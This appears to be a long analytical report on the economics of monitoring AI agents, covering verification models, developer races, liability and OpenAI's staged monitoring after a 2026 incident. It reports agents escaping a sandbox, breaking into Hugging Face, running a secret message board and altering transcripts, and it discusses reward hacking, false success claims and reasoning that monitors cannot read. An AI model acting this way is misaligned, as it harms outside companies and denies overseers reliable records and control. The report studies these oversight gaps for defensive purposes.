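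Su concludes instead that a team unable to verify results should not buy more capability. That may be sensible on safety grounds, but under the theorem, weak verification makes the large model the better buy. Su also states that the threshold rises as the large model becomes more expensive relative to the small one, but in the formula it falls or stays the same. If the large model costs 3.5 in the example, the threshold drops from 10 to 5 for an operator that verifies at least two-thirds of results, and stays at 10 for one that verifies a third. The theorem does support the claim that good verification can allow an operator to use a smaller model on valuable tasks. It can't be used to decide how much verification to buy, because it treats the level of verification as fixed and leaves out its cost.

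The theorem also depends on agents working harder for a bonus, which Su's experiment gives little reason to expect. Su gave two language models 60 tasks with checkable answers. A prompt promising a bonus and continued employment changed the success rate from 90% to 87%, a difference that could easily be chance. Sending the more valuable tasks to a larger model, checking every result and allowing one retry raised the success rate from 90% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su made these three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the checks contributed.

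In a separate simulation, Su programmed the agent to respond to bonuses and sometimes to claim success falsely. Removing verification raised the value produced per unit of resources by 14%. But when the operator also counted the bonuses it paid, some for false claims, removing verification lowered net value by 8.7%. Whether the checks seem worthwhile can therefore depend on which costs the operator counts.

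### What happens when every firm checks more

The models above hold wages and prices fixed, which is reasonable for one firm but not for a whole economy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) lets wages and prices adjust, and finds that firms do not necessarily buy too little verification.

Each firm in Pinter's model owns some AI capacity and hands it to an agent. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without delivering working software. It chooses the split that maximises

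*m*·Π(*a*) + *ψ*·ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

where Π is the firm's profit, *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the unauthorised task, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the reward for diversion levels off. The firm can't directly control the split.

After the agent chooses, the firm hires workers and combines their labour with the AI's output. The total number of workers is fixed, so wages adjust until all of them have jobs. Finally, an economy-wide disaster may destroy part of every firm's output. The probability of a disaster is 1 − e^(−*ξX*), which rises with the total amount of diversion *X*. The disaster reduces profits, but the agent keeps its reward for the unauthorised task.

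Falling wages partly limit diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI output and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents give some weight to profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

The risk of a common disaster has the opposite effect. More diversion makes the disaster more likely, so firms can expect to keep less of their profit, and useful work becomes less attractive to the agents. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

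Pinter then lets firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for faulty software. An amount *s* of verification reduces the agent's weight on the unauthorised task from *ψ* to *ψ*·e^(−*s*). The cost of verification is proportional to *s*².

In Pinter's model, firms buy slightly too much verification when there is no risk of a common disaster. Each firm estimates the benefit at current wages. But when all of them verify more, agents do more useful work, firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so the agents return to some of their diversion. Society loses because firms get less useful work from the verification than they expected when they paid for it, not because wages are higher, since workers gain what owners lose. Welfare, which Pinter measures by households' consumption over time,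 would rise if all firms cut verification a little.

When firms share a risk, verification at one firm also protects the others. Firms ignore this benefit, which leads them to buy too little verification, so the overall effect could go either way. Pinter gives a numerical example in which agents divert 37% of capacity and there is a 4.3% chance of a disaster that would destroy half of all income. Putting these numbers into the model's formulas gives a wage effect of about −0.006 and a benefit from lower risk of about +0.024, in units of welfare per unit of verification, so more verification would raise welfare in this example. If the probability of disaster were about 1% and the firms' choices stayed the same, the two effects would roughly cancel.

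Pinter concludes more firmly that moving money from AI capacity to verification improves welfare. A firm that has chosen both amounts to maximise its own gain gets the same extra useful work from the last dollar spent on each. If all firms move a little money from capacity to verification, they keep about the same amount of useful work, so wages hardly change. Their agents divert less, which makes the common disaster less likely. The lower risk makes useful work more attractive, so output rises slightly. In the numerical example, this shift improves welfare by about 0.037 per unit of verification, roughly twice as much as adding verification without cutting capacity. Without a common risk, the gain is zero.

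These results depend on several assumptions. The wage effect requires a limited supply of workers whose labour becomes more valuable when firms have more useful AI output. It may also depend on timing, since Pinter finds that, in the version of the model without verification, the wage effect no longer distorts investment in AI capacity if firms hire before their agents choose. The results for verification cover only small, coordinated changes by firms that have each already chosen the amounts best for themselves. They also require the feedback from common risk to be weak enough that each increase in diversion sets off a smaller one. A subsidy for verification might not shift spending in the same way, so it would need its own analysis.

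The model also covers only one use of monitoring, discouraging agents from pursuing the wrong goal. An honest attempt at useful work that fails does not count as diversion, so the finding that firms may verify too much does not extend to checks for ordinary mistakes.

Nobody has measured the common risk. Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to estimate it for an imaginary economy of software firms. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss over a year. These estimates do not settle whether firms would buy too much or too little verification.

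### Races between developers

In Pinter's model, firms gain nothing by being first. Other economists and philosophers have studied races in which one developer wins most of the reward, so safety work also lets a rival get ahead. In these models, safety means any precaution that takes resources from speed or performance, and monitoring would be only one such precaution.

The best-known version is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0, so when *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI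 via a Windfall Clause* (2021) built on the same structure.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It prefers to do this if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)·*s*, its expected payoff if the leader wins. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the highest safety level it can choose is 0.2, which gives an 80% probability of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, that probability falls to 60%. A leader that is ahead by at least *e* can choose complete safety and still win.

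Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average probability of disaster from 67% to 83%. The direction of this effect is more informative than the percentages, which mean little because the model assumes that a developer with no safety measures is certain to cause a disaster.

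*Racing to the Precipice* also concludes that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a good objection to the claim about a team's own capability. Leaders who learn that their system is close to being dangerous may decide to invest far more in safety, but in the model their goals stay the same.

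*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of compute affects developers who need it for both safety and performance. Each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. If the developers are alike, a higher compute price makes them safer only when performance grows faster than safety as they add compute. This is probably because a shortage of compute then reduces performance more than safety. If safety grows faster, a higher price makes the race more dangerous. A tax on compute would also make monitoring more expensive, so it would not necessarily lead to more checking.

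Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the probability of disaster as low as desired. It usually helps to subsidise a developer that considers safety much harder to achieve than its rivals do. But subsidising one that is only slightly more cautious often makes disaster more likely, perhaps because the subsidy closes the gap between competitors and makes them race harder.

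*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

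They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet firms keep racing. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below this threshold. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety, according to a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

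Joining a race can be rational even when its expected value is negative. Suppose that being first and avoiding a catastrophe is worth 10 to a firm, that every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, and that the probability of a catastrophe is 20% if anyone builds AGI. A firm with no rivals would expect 8 − 20 = −12 from building AGI, so it would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out has an expected value of −20, while joining with an even chance of winning has an expected value of 4 − 20 = −16, so the firm should join.

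*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this argument. If every firm suffers the catastrophe equally, the loss appears on both sides of each firm's comparison and cancels out, so even an enormous loss does not delay deployment. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it.

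The loss cancels completely only if a firm's own decision does not change the probability of catastrophe. In the example, if joining the race raised that probability from 20% to more than about 24%, the firm would do better to stay out. A large developer therefore has a reason to stay out if its entry would cause rivals to cut safety, while a small firm that barely affects the overall risk has almost no such reason.

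These models are most relevant to a few developers competing for a decisive lead. Most firms that run agents are not in that position. A company that sells automated bookkeeping, for example, can survive as the second-best supplier, and it may lose more business from a serious error than from slightly slower service.

### Customers, liability and shared standards

Customers who can recognise reliable agents will pay more for them, so competition can also increase checking. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. A check that stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files makes the agent both safer and more useful. But the paper argues that AI firms neglect research into catastrophic risks because the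 race for market dominance forces them to concentrate on the short term.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose that the firm bears 10% of the loss from its agent's errors, its customers bear 40% and outsiders bear 50%. If customers can't judge reliability before they buy, the firm buys 3.2 units of checking. If they can, and they pay in full for the losses they avoid, the firm acts as though it bore 50% of the loss and buys 6.4 units. This closes most of the gap to the best amount, 7.8 units, and reduces the expected loss to outsiders from 10 to 2. Outsiders benefit even if customers don't care about them, as long as the same checks protect both.

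Some checks protect only outsiders. A customer who hires an agent to send out advertising may be happy for it to ignore other people's privacy, and would not pay for a monitor that stopped it. Liability can give the firm a reason to run these checks by making it pay for the harm. In the example, full liability to outsiders would raise checking from 6.4 to 7.8 units. Even if outsiders recovered only half of their losses on average, checking would rise to 7.2 units.

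Liability works much less well for rare disasters, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. An expected loss of 100 might be a 1% chance of losing 10,000. A firm with assets of 500 would have an expected loss of only 5, so it acts as though it bore 5% of the loss and buys only 1.8 units of checking. Requiring insurance could help if the insurer had enough money to cover the loss and based its premiums on how much the firm checks. Neither courts nor insurers can do much about a catastrophe that destroys them too, which is the case the race models consider. But for smaller disasters, liability stops the loss from cancelling out, because the firm that caused the harm pays more than its rivals do.

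A shared standard can require a minimum level of checking before any harm occurs, and it prevents firms from gaining an advantage over rivals by checking less. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda suggest that this explains why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing heavily in the race. A firm may want to be more careful but be unable to do so without falling behind unless its competitors do the same.

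To set a standard, a regulator has to know how much checking is appropriate. Suppose it requires 7.8 units everywhere, but one firm's agents do low-risk work with an unchecked loss of 10. That firm and its customers would be better off with 3.2 units, because the standard raises the total of checking costs and remaining losses from 5.2 to 8.0. Under liability, the firm would choose the lower amount. A standard therefore makes most sense for work where errors could cause more harm than a firm could pay for, and liability for other work. Pinter's results also suggest caution about standards for agents' conduct. Requiring more verification could lower welfare if the common risk is small, whereas moving money from AI capacity to verification would not, at least for small changes.

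Firms can sometimes improve matters without a regulator. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm can lead its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to safer development, and all of them may be better off. A publicly supported project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. Another proposal is a windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would work like reducing enmity, because losing the race would no longer mean losing everything.

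Commitments and standards work only if outsiders can tell whether a firm is keeping to them. Monitoring overhead is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor target because a firm could meet a 20% requirement by running reviews that its agents ignore. Tests with planted errors are imperfect but better, because they measure how many errors the monitor catches and whether the agent then corrects them.

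## Company practice: what monitoring costs and how rivals have behaved

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of four unnamed services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Part of the harm was therefore an external loss, borne by other companies. In August, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and published an estimate of how much compute the monitoring uses.

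### What OpenAI monitors

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use of its most capable models and the reinforcement learning runs that trained them. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for the results the developer wants. Other training runs and other uses of models with tools could go unmonitored.

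OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system's several stages. The first is a set of activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. They check the agent's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

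If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone stops the agent. This process can limit the damage from actions that can't be undone, but it doesn't check them beforehand.

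OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. At that level, a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI then extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

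It estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. The base for that percentage excludes the compute that reinforcement learning uses to update the model after each round of attempts.

How much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total compute depends on what share of that compute goes to monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose that share. At 20% overhead, monitoring would add 2% to the total if monitored work made up 10% of OpenAI's compute, and 10% if it made up half.

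OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that had four automated layers by late October: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. People respond after these layers have run. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

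### Why staged monitoring can use little compute

A model already produces internal activations as it generates each token, so a small detector can inspect them without processing the text again. This avoids most of the compute that a separate reviewer needs to read an agent's history.

Take an example with made-up numbers. A detector runs on everything and uses 0.5% as much compute as the agent. When it flags a piece of work, a reviewing model reads it, using half the compute that the agent used to produce it. The reviewer passes 5% of what it reads to an investigator, which uses five times as much compute as the agent did on that work. If the detector flags a share *e* of all work, then

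overhead = 0.5% + *e* × 50% + *e* × 5% × 500% = 0.5% + 75% × *e*

| Share of work the detector flags | Monitoring overhead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 8.0% |
| 26% | 20% |
| 100% | 75.5% |

Serious violations are rare, so nearly all of the detector's flags are false alarms. The overhead therefore depends mostly on the detector's false alarm rate.

In this example, a 20% overhead would mean that the detector flags about a quarter of all work. OpenAI's system may flag far less and use more compute on each case, because the later stages examine an agent's full history, which can be very long.

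Staging also reduces the number of false alarms that reach people. Suppose that ten out of a million pieces of work contain a serious violation. The detector catches 95% of violations and flags 2% of sound work. The reviewer catches 90% of the violations it sees and passes on 5% of the sound work. The investigator catches 95% of the violations it sees and raises an alarm on 2% of the sound work. If the stages make their mistakes independently, the system catches 8.1 of the ten violations on average and sends staff about 20 false alarms. Without the detector, the reviewer would have to read everything. The system would catch 8.6 violations on average, but it would use about 37 times as much compute and send staff about 1,000 false alarms.

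The drawback is that a violation the detector misses never reaches the later stages. In the example, better investigators could not raise the share of violations caught above 95%, however much compute they used. It makes sense to set the detector to flag too much rather than too little, because its false alarms only use compute, while an investigator's false alarms interrupt people and may stop a training run.

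### A code reviewer that accepts more missed errors

OpenAI made the opposite choice for a system that checks code for errors. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer trained as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. OpenAI chose to accept somewhat more missed errors in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong.

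They want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, C_saved is what the author saves by learning of the fault, and the other two costs are the author's time to check the comment and the damage a false alarm does.

Suppose the author needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20 minutes. If catching a bug now saves 60 minutes later, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 37.5% sure. If catching it saves only 15 minutes, the reviewer should be at least 86% sure. If catching a typo saves only 5 minutes, the reviewer should not comment even when it is certain, because the author would need longer than that to check the comment. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a researcher's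 personal notebook.

This formula has the same structure as the break-even rule for a single check, but it leaves out the compute for the review because the reviewer has already used it by the time it finds something to comment on. The reviewer can therefore use the formula to decide whether to comment, but the operator needs the full break-even rule to decide whether to run a review. OpenAI reviews every internal pull request automatically.

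The best threshold also depends on who receives the alarm. Trębacz and colleagues prefer an oversensitive check when they check code during training, because the alarms go to an automated process that scores the model. A developer has to read each comment and may lose trust in an oversensitive reviewer. Operators of payment software should still want more comments than the reviewer's default setting provides, because a missed fault there could do far more damage. The reviewer's instructions can be changed for each project, from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to reporting as many as possible.

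GPT-5 found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole program and could run it. Training it specifically for review helped further. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code, which was fast but hid how the change affected the rest of the program.

#### Small budgets and model-written code

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much compute the reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of known serious faults even with a small fraction of the tokens the other model had used to write the code. More compute mostly improved its confidence estimates and reduced false alarms. They argue that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while finding a fault usually takes only a few well-chosen tests.

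An earlier reviewer had found the known faults in this experiment, and people had confirmed them. The results therefore exclude any fault that both reviewers would miss, and probably overstate the share of all faults that a small budget would catch.

As the budget fell, the reviewer lost accuracy faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots, which other researchers have found when models check their own solutions. Model-written code might also have subtler faults. Either way, an operator whose agents write most of the code should not base its review budget on tests of code written by people.

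In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. If each Codex pull request that drew comments had just one, the reviews would lead to changes in about 17% of all Codex pull requests, or about one in six.

Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but the 7-point gap and the faster loss of accuracy on small budgets suggest that it does somewhat worse on model-written code. How often authors act is an imperfect measure, since they may make a needless change or ignore a real fault, and it doesn't account for errors the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer finished changes that later needed a bug fix, which is more direct evidence that the reviews work, though they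 give no figures. They warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Comparing overheads

Anthropic has published compute overhead figures for a system with a different purpose. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen customer conversations for attempts to get dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that the first version added 23.7% to inference compute and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In early 2026, it reported that a new version added about 1% and refused 0.05%. The new version runs a light check on all traffic and a heavier classifier on suspicious exchanges.

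| System | What it checks | Where it runs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged monitoring, August 2026 | Agents' conduct | Training and evaluations with tools, and all use of Astra with tools | About 20% of monitored inference |
| OpenAI's code reviewer, 2025 | Correctness of programs | Deployment | A small fraction of the tokens used to write the code finds many known serious faults |
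| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Dangerous requests and answers | Deployment | 23.7% |
| Anthropic's later version, 2026 | Dangerous requests and answers | Deployment | About 1% |

Only Anthropic's two versions do the same job, so comparing them shows how much compute a better design can save. The difference between 1% and 20% doesn't establish that OpenAI's system is inefficient, because the two companies' systems monitor different things. A conversation about weapons is usually short and contains most of the evidence, whereas an agent can run for days and take steps that look suspicious only in combination. OpenAI's agents also have access to tools and networks during training, so its investigators have to check what the agents did as well as what they wrote.

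The system closest to OpenAI's first stage comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and trained the probes to detect it as the model runs. Like OpenAI's classifiers, the probes check conduct. Goodfire calls them efficient, but this claim can't be compared with OpenAI's 20% without knowing how much compute is used after a probe raises an alarm.

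Reading the record after an incident can also take a lot of compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI models to help investigate the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a secret message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 worth of model access. METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million.

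OpenAI's own investigation probably used much more. Experts told Forlini that its compute likely cost between $4 million and $15 million. At a 20% overhead, that money would pay for monitoring $20 million to $75 million of inference.

Whether monitoring is worthwhile also depends on how likely an incident is. Suppose a company runs $50 million worth of agent inference, with a 10% chance of one such incident. Monitoring all of it costs $10 million. Even a monitor that always prevented the incident would break even only if the incident would have caused at least $100 million in losses. An investigation on the scale of OpenAI's would account for 4% to 15% of that. The rest would have to come from delayed research, lost business and harm to the victims, and a company that didn't count the harm to victims could conclude that monitoring was not worthwhile.

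### Did OpenAI monitor too little?

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own report on the incident, which says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning "would have caught the initial relevant activity". The system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. So by OpenAI's account, a check that could have prevented an external loss was feasible, but OpenAI was not running it on the agents involved.

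This is a judgement in hindsight. OpenAI built the current system after learning what the agents had done, so success on that incident is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different one. The written record was also not entirely reliable, since METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed others. Henry points out that METR's evidence came mostly from what the agents wrote, and that neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query the main model afterwards.

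It is harder to say that competition caused the gap. The economic models predict that a firm will do too little checking if others bear much of the loss, and even less if checking lets a rival get ahead. But OpenAI says it had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest. If it underestimated the danger of a cybersecurity test, it could have left the agents unmonitored even without rivals. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' records is "101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, the mistake would be hard to excuse as a difficult judgement about risk, though he may not be impartial, because OpenAI's agents attacked his company.

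The timing of the new spending doesn't settle the matter either. After a public incident, a firm has reason to raise its estimate of the danger, and it can expect to bear more of the loss from the next one through damage to its reputation and pressure from regulators. Both changes would lead it to spend more on monitoring even if competition stayed the same. Measuring the effect of competition would require knowing what OpenAI would have spent without rivals, which nobody can observe.

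OpenAI also gave Astra as a reason for the change. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety policy had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level, so a promise made before the danger appeared may have had some effect.

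#### What the pause cost

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. Such a pause would be unlikely under a simple race model.

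The burden was mostly delay and engineering work, which the 20% overhead does not include. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down the service that ran programs for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

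After the restrictions of August 7, by contrast, researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models in these workloads fell by a further 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total compute fell by only about 2%. The restrictions therefore slowed work on Astra without leaving much compute idle.

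This means that a company loses less by restricting its most dangerous model than the size of the cut suggests, and that restricting one model may do little to slow the company as a whole. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion and argues that people discussing the pace of AI should consider where the displaced compute goes.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the company would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, because the cost reflects internal research. The Next Web notes that absorbing this cost adds to the financial burden on OpenAI, which does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and is preparing to go public.

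The promise is fairly weak evidence about competition. Monitoring a training run costs the same however many customers later use the model, so a firm would have little reason to raise its price per token even without rivals. Monitoring that runs every time a customer uses an agent would be a better test, because its cost rises with sales and a competitor could undercut the price by leaving it out.

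Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems and to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. The statement, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, doesn't give separate amounts for the two, so readers can't use it to compare the increase in monitoring with the growth in OpenAI's other work.

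### How rivals responded

A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company said those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

Anthropic may already have had enough monitoring, in which case it had less to gain from stopping and its decision to continue would not suggest underinvestment. It may instead have been reluctant to fall behind, which would have given it a reason to judge its own safeguards generously. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection, though Axios reports that they did not technically escape a sandbox. An outsider would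 need to know how much of each company's training and testing its monitors covered, and how many violations they caught, to tell which explanation is right. Companies choose which of these facts to publish and have little reason to publish unflattering ones.

OpenAI's closest rival did not pause in response to OpenAI's pause, but no company visibly raced to take advantage of it. OpenAI and that rival were both preparing to go public and releasing some models first to selected partners. Andrew Freedman, who helped found the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

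The leading AI companies also signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged governments to help build tools that could slow the automated development of AI, The Next Web reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating this "across labs and across countries".

The letter fits the economists' explanation of why firms in a race call for regulation, but it is limited evidence because signing a letter takes almost no money or effort. The letter is also about the pace of development, and a company could support a slower pace without spending more on monitoring.

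OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, the state's law on the safety of the most capable AI models, to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The change would set a shared standard for all of these developers.

OpenAI may have wanted the rule because it feared that less careful rivals would undercut it. But it had already paid for such a system, so the rule would probably cost it little and could be expensive for developers that had not. Its request is therefore consistent with wanting safer competitors or with merely wanting to raise their costs. Either way, the benefit to the public would depend on whether the required monitoring caught enough violations to justify its compute.

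### The 2023 compute pledge

An earlier promise shows why outsiders should be cautious about announcements of this kind. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to this amount. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

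The 20% in the pledge was for alignment research, such as experiments on how to train and supervise future models. It is unrelated to the 20% overhead that OpenAI reported in 2026. Monitoring compute is used to check particular agents while they work. A company could do a lot of alignment research and little or no monitoring, or the reverse, so the pledge is not direct evidence that OpenAI did too little monitoring.

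OpenAI's pledge shows how a promised percentage can mislead. It covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by mid-2023. If total compute then grew fivefold, for example, delivering the full amount at once would have taken only 4% of the new total, and spreading it evenly over four years would have taken 1% a year. The monitoring figure has a similar weakness, since OpenAI could keep to a 20% overhead while monitoring a shrinking share of its work.

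Companies also have a more immediate reason to spend on monitoring than on research. The effects of cutting a research team's compute may not appear for years, while a monitor can stop a breach next week. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI knew how much harm a missing monitor could do. A company may well keep its promises on monitoring better than its promises on research, at least while people remember the incident.

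### When a more efficient model is harder to monitor

Competition can weaken monitoring even if a company never cuts its monitoring budget. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra used a method called recurrent depth, which reduces the compute needed for each request. This is valuable when customers are complaining about prices. But with this method the model does part of its reasoning without writing it out in ordinary language, so people and language models have less to read when they check what it is doing and why.

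In the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra did significantly worse on this measure than GPT-5.6 Sol. The decrease may have other causes besides the new method. OpenAI's activation classifiers may make up for some of the loss because they don't need the reasoning to be in ordinary language, but the later stages of its system do examine written reasoning.

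A firm might still choose such a model if it reduces total compute. Suppose the firm's agents use 100 units of compute and its monitors use 20. A new method cuts the agents' compute to 70 units but doubles the monitoring overhead, from 20% to 40% of the agents' compute. The monitors then use 28 units, eight more than before, but the total falls from 120 to 98.

But extra compute may not recover information that the model never wrote down. If the monitors used to catch 80% of violations and now catch 60%, twice as many get through. The firm keeps the whole saving of 22 units, while others bear some of the additional harm. A regulator that looked only at monitoring overhead would see it rise from 20% to 40% and might conclude that the firm had become more careful.
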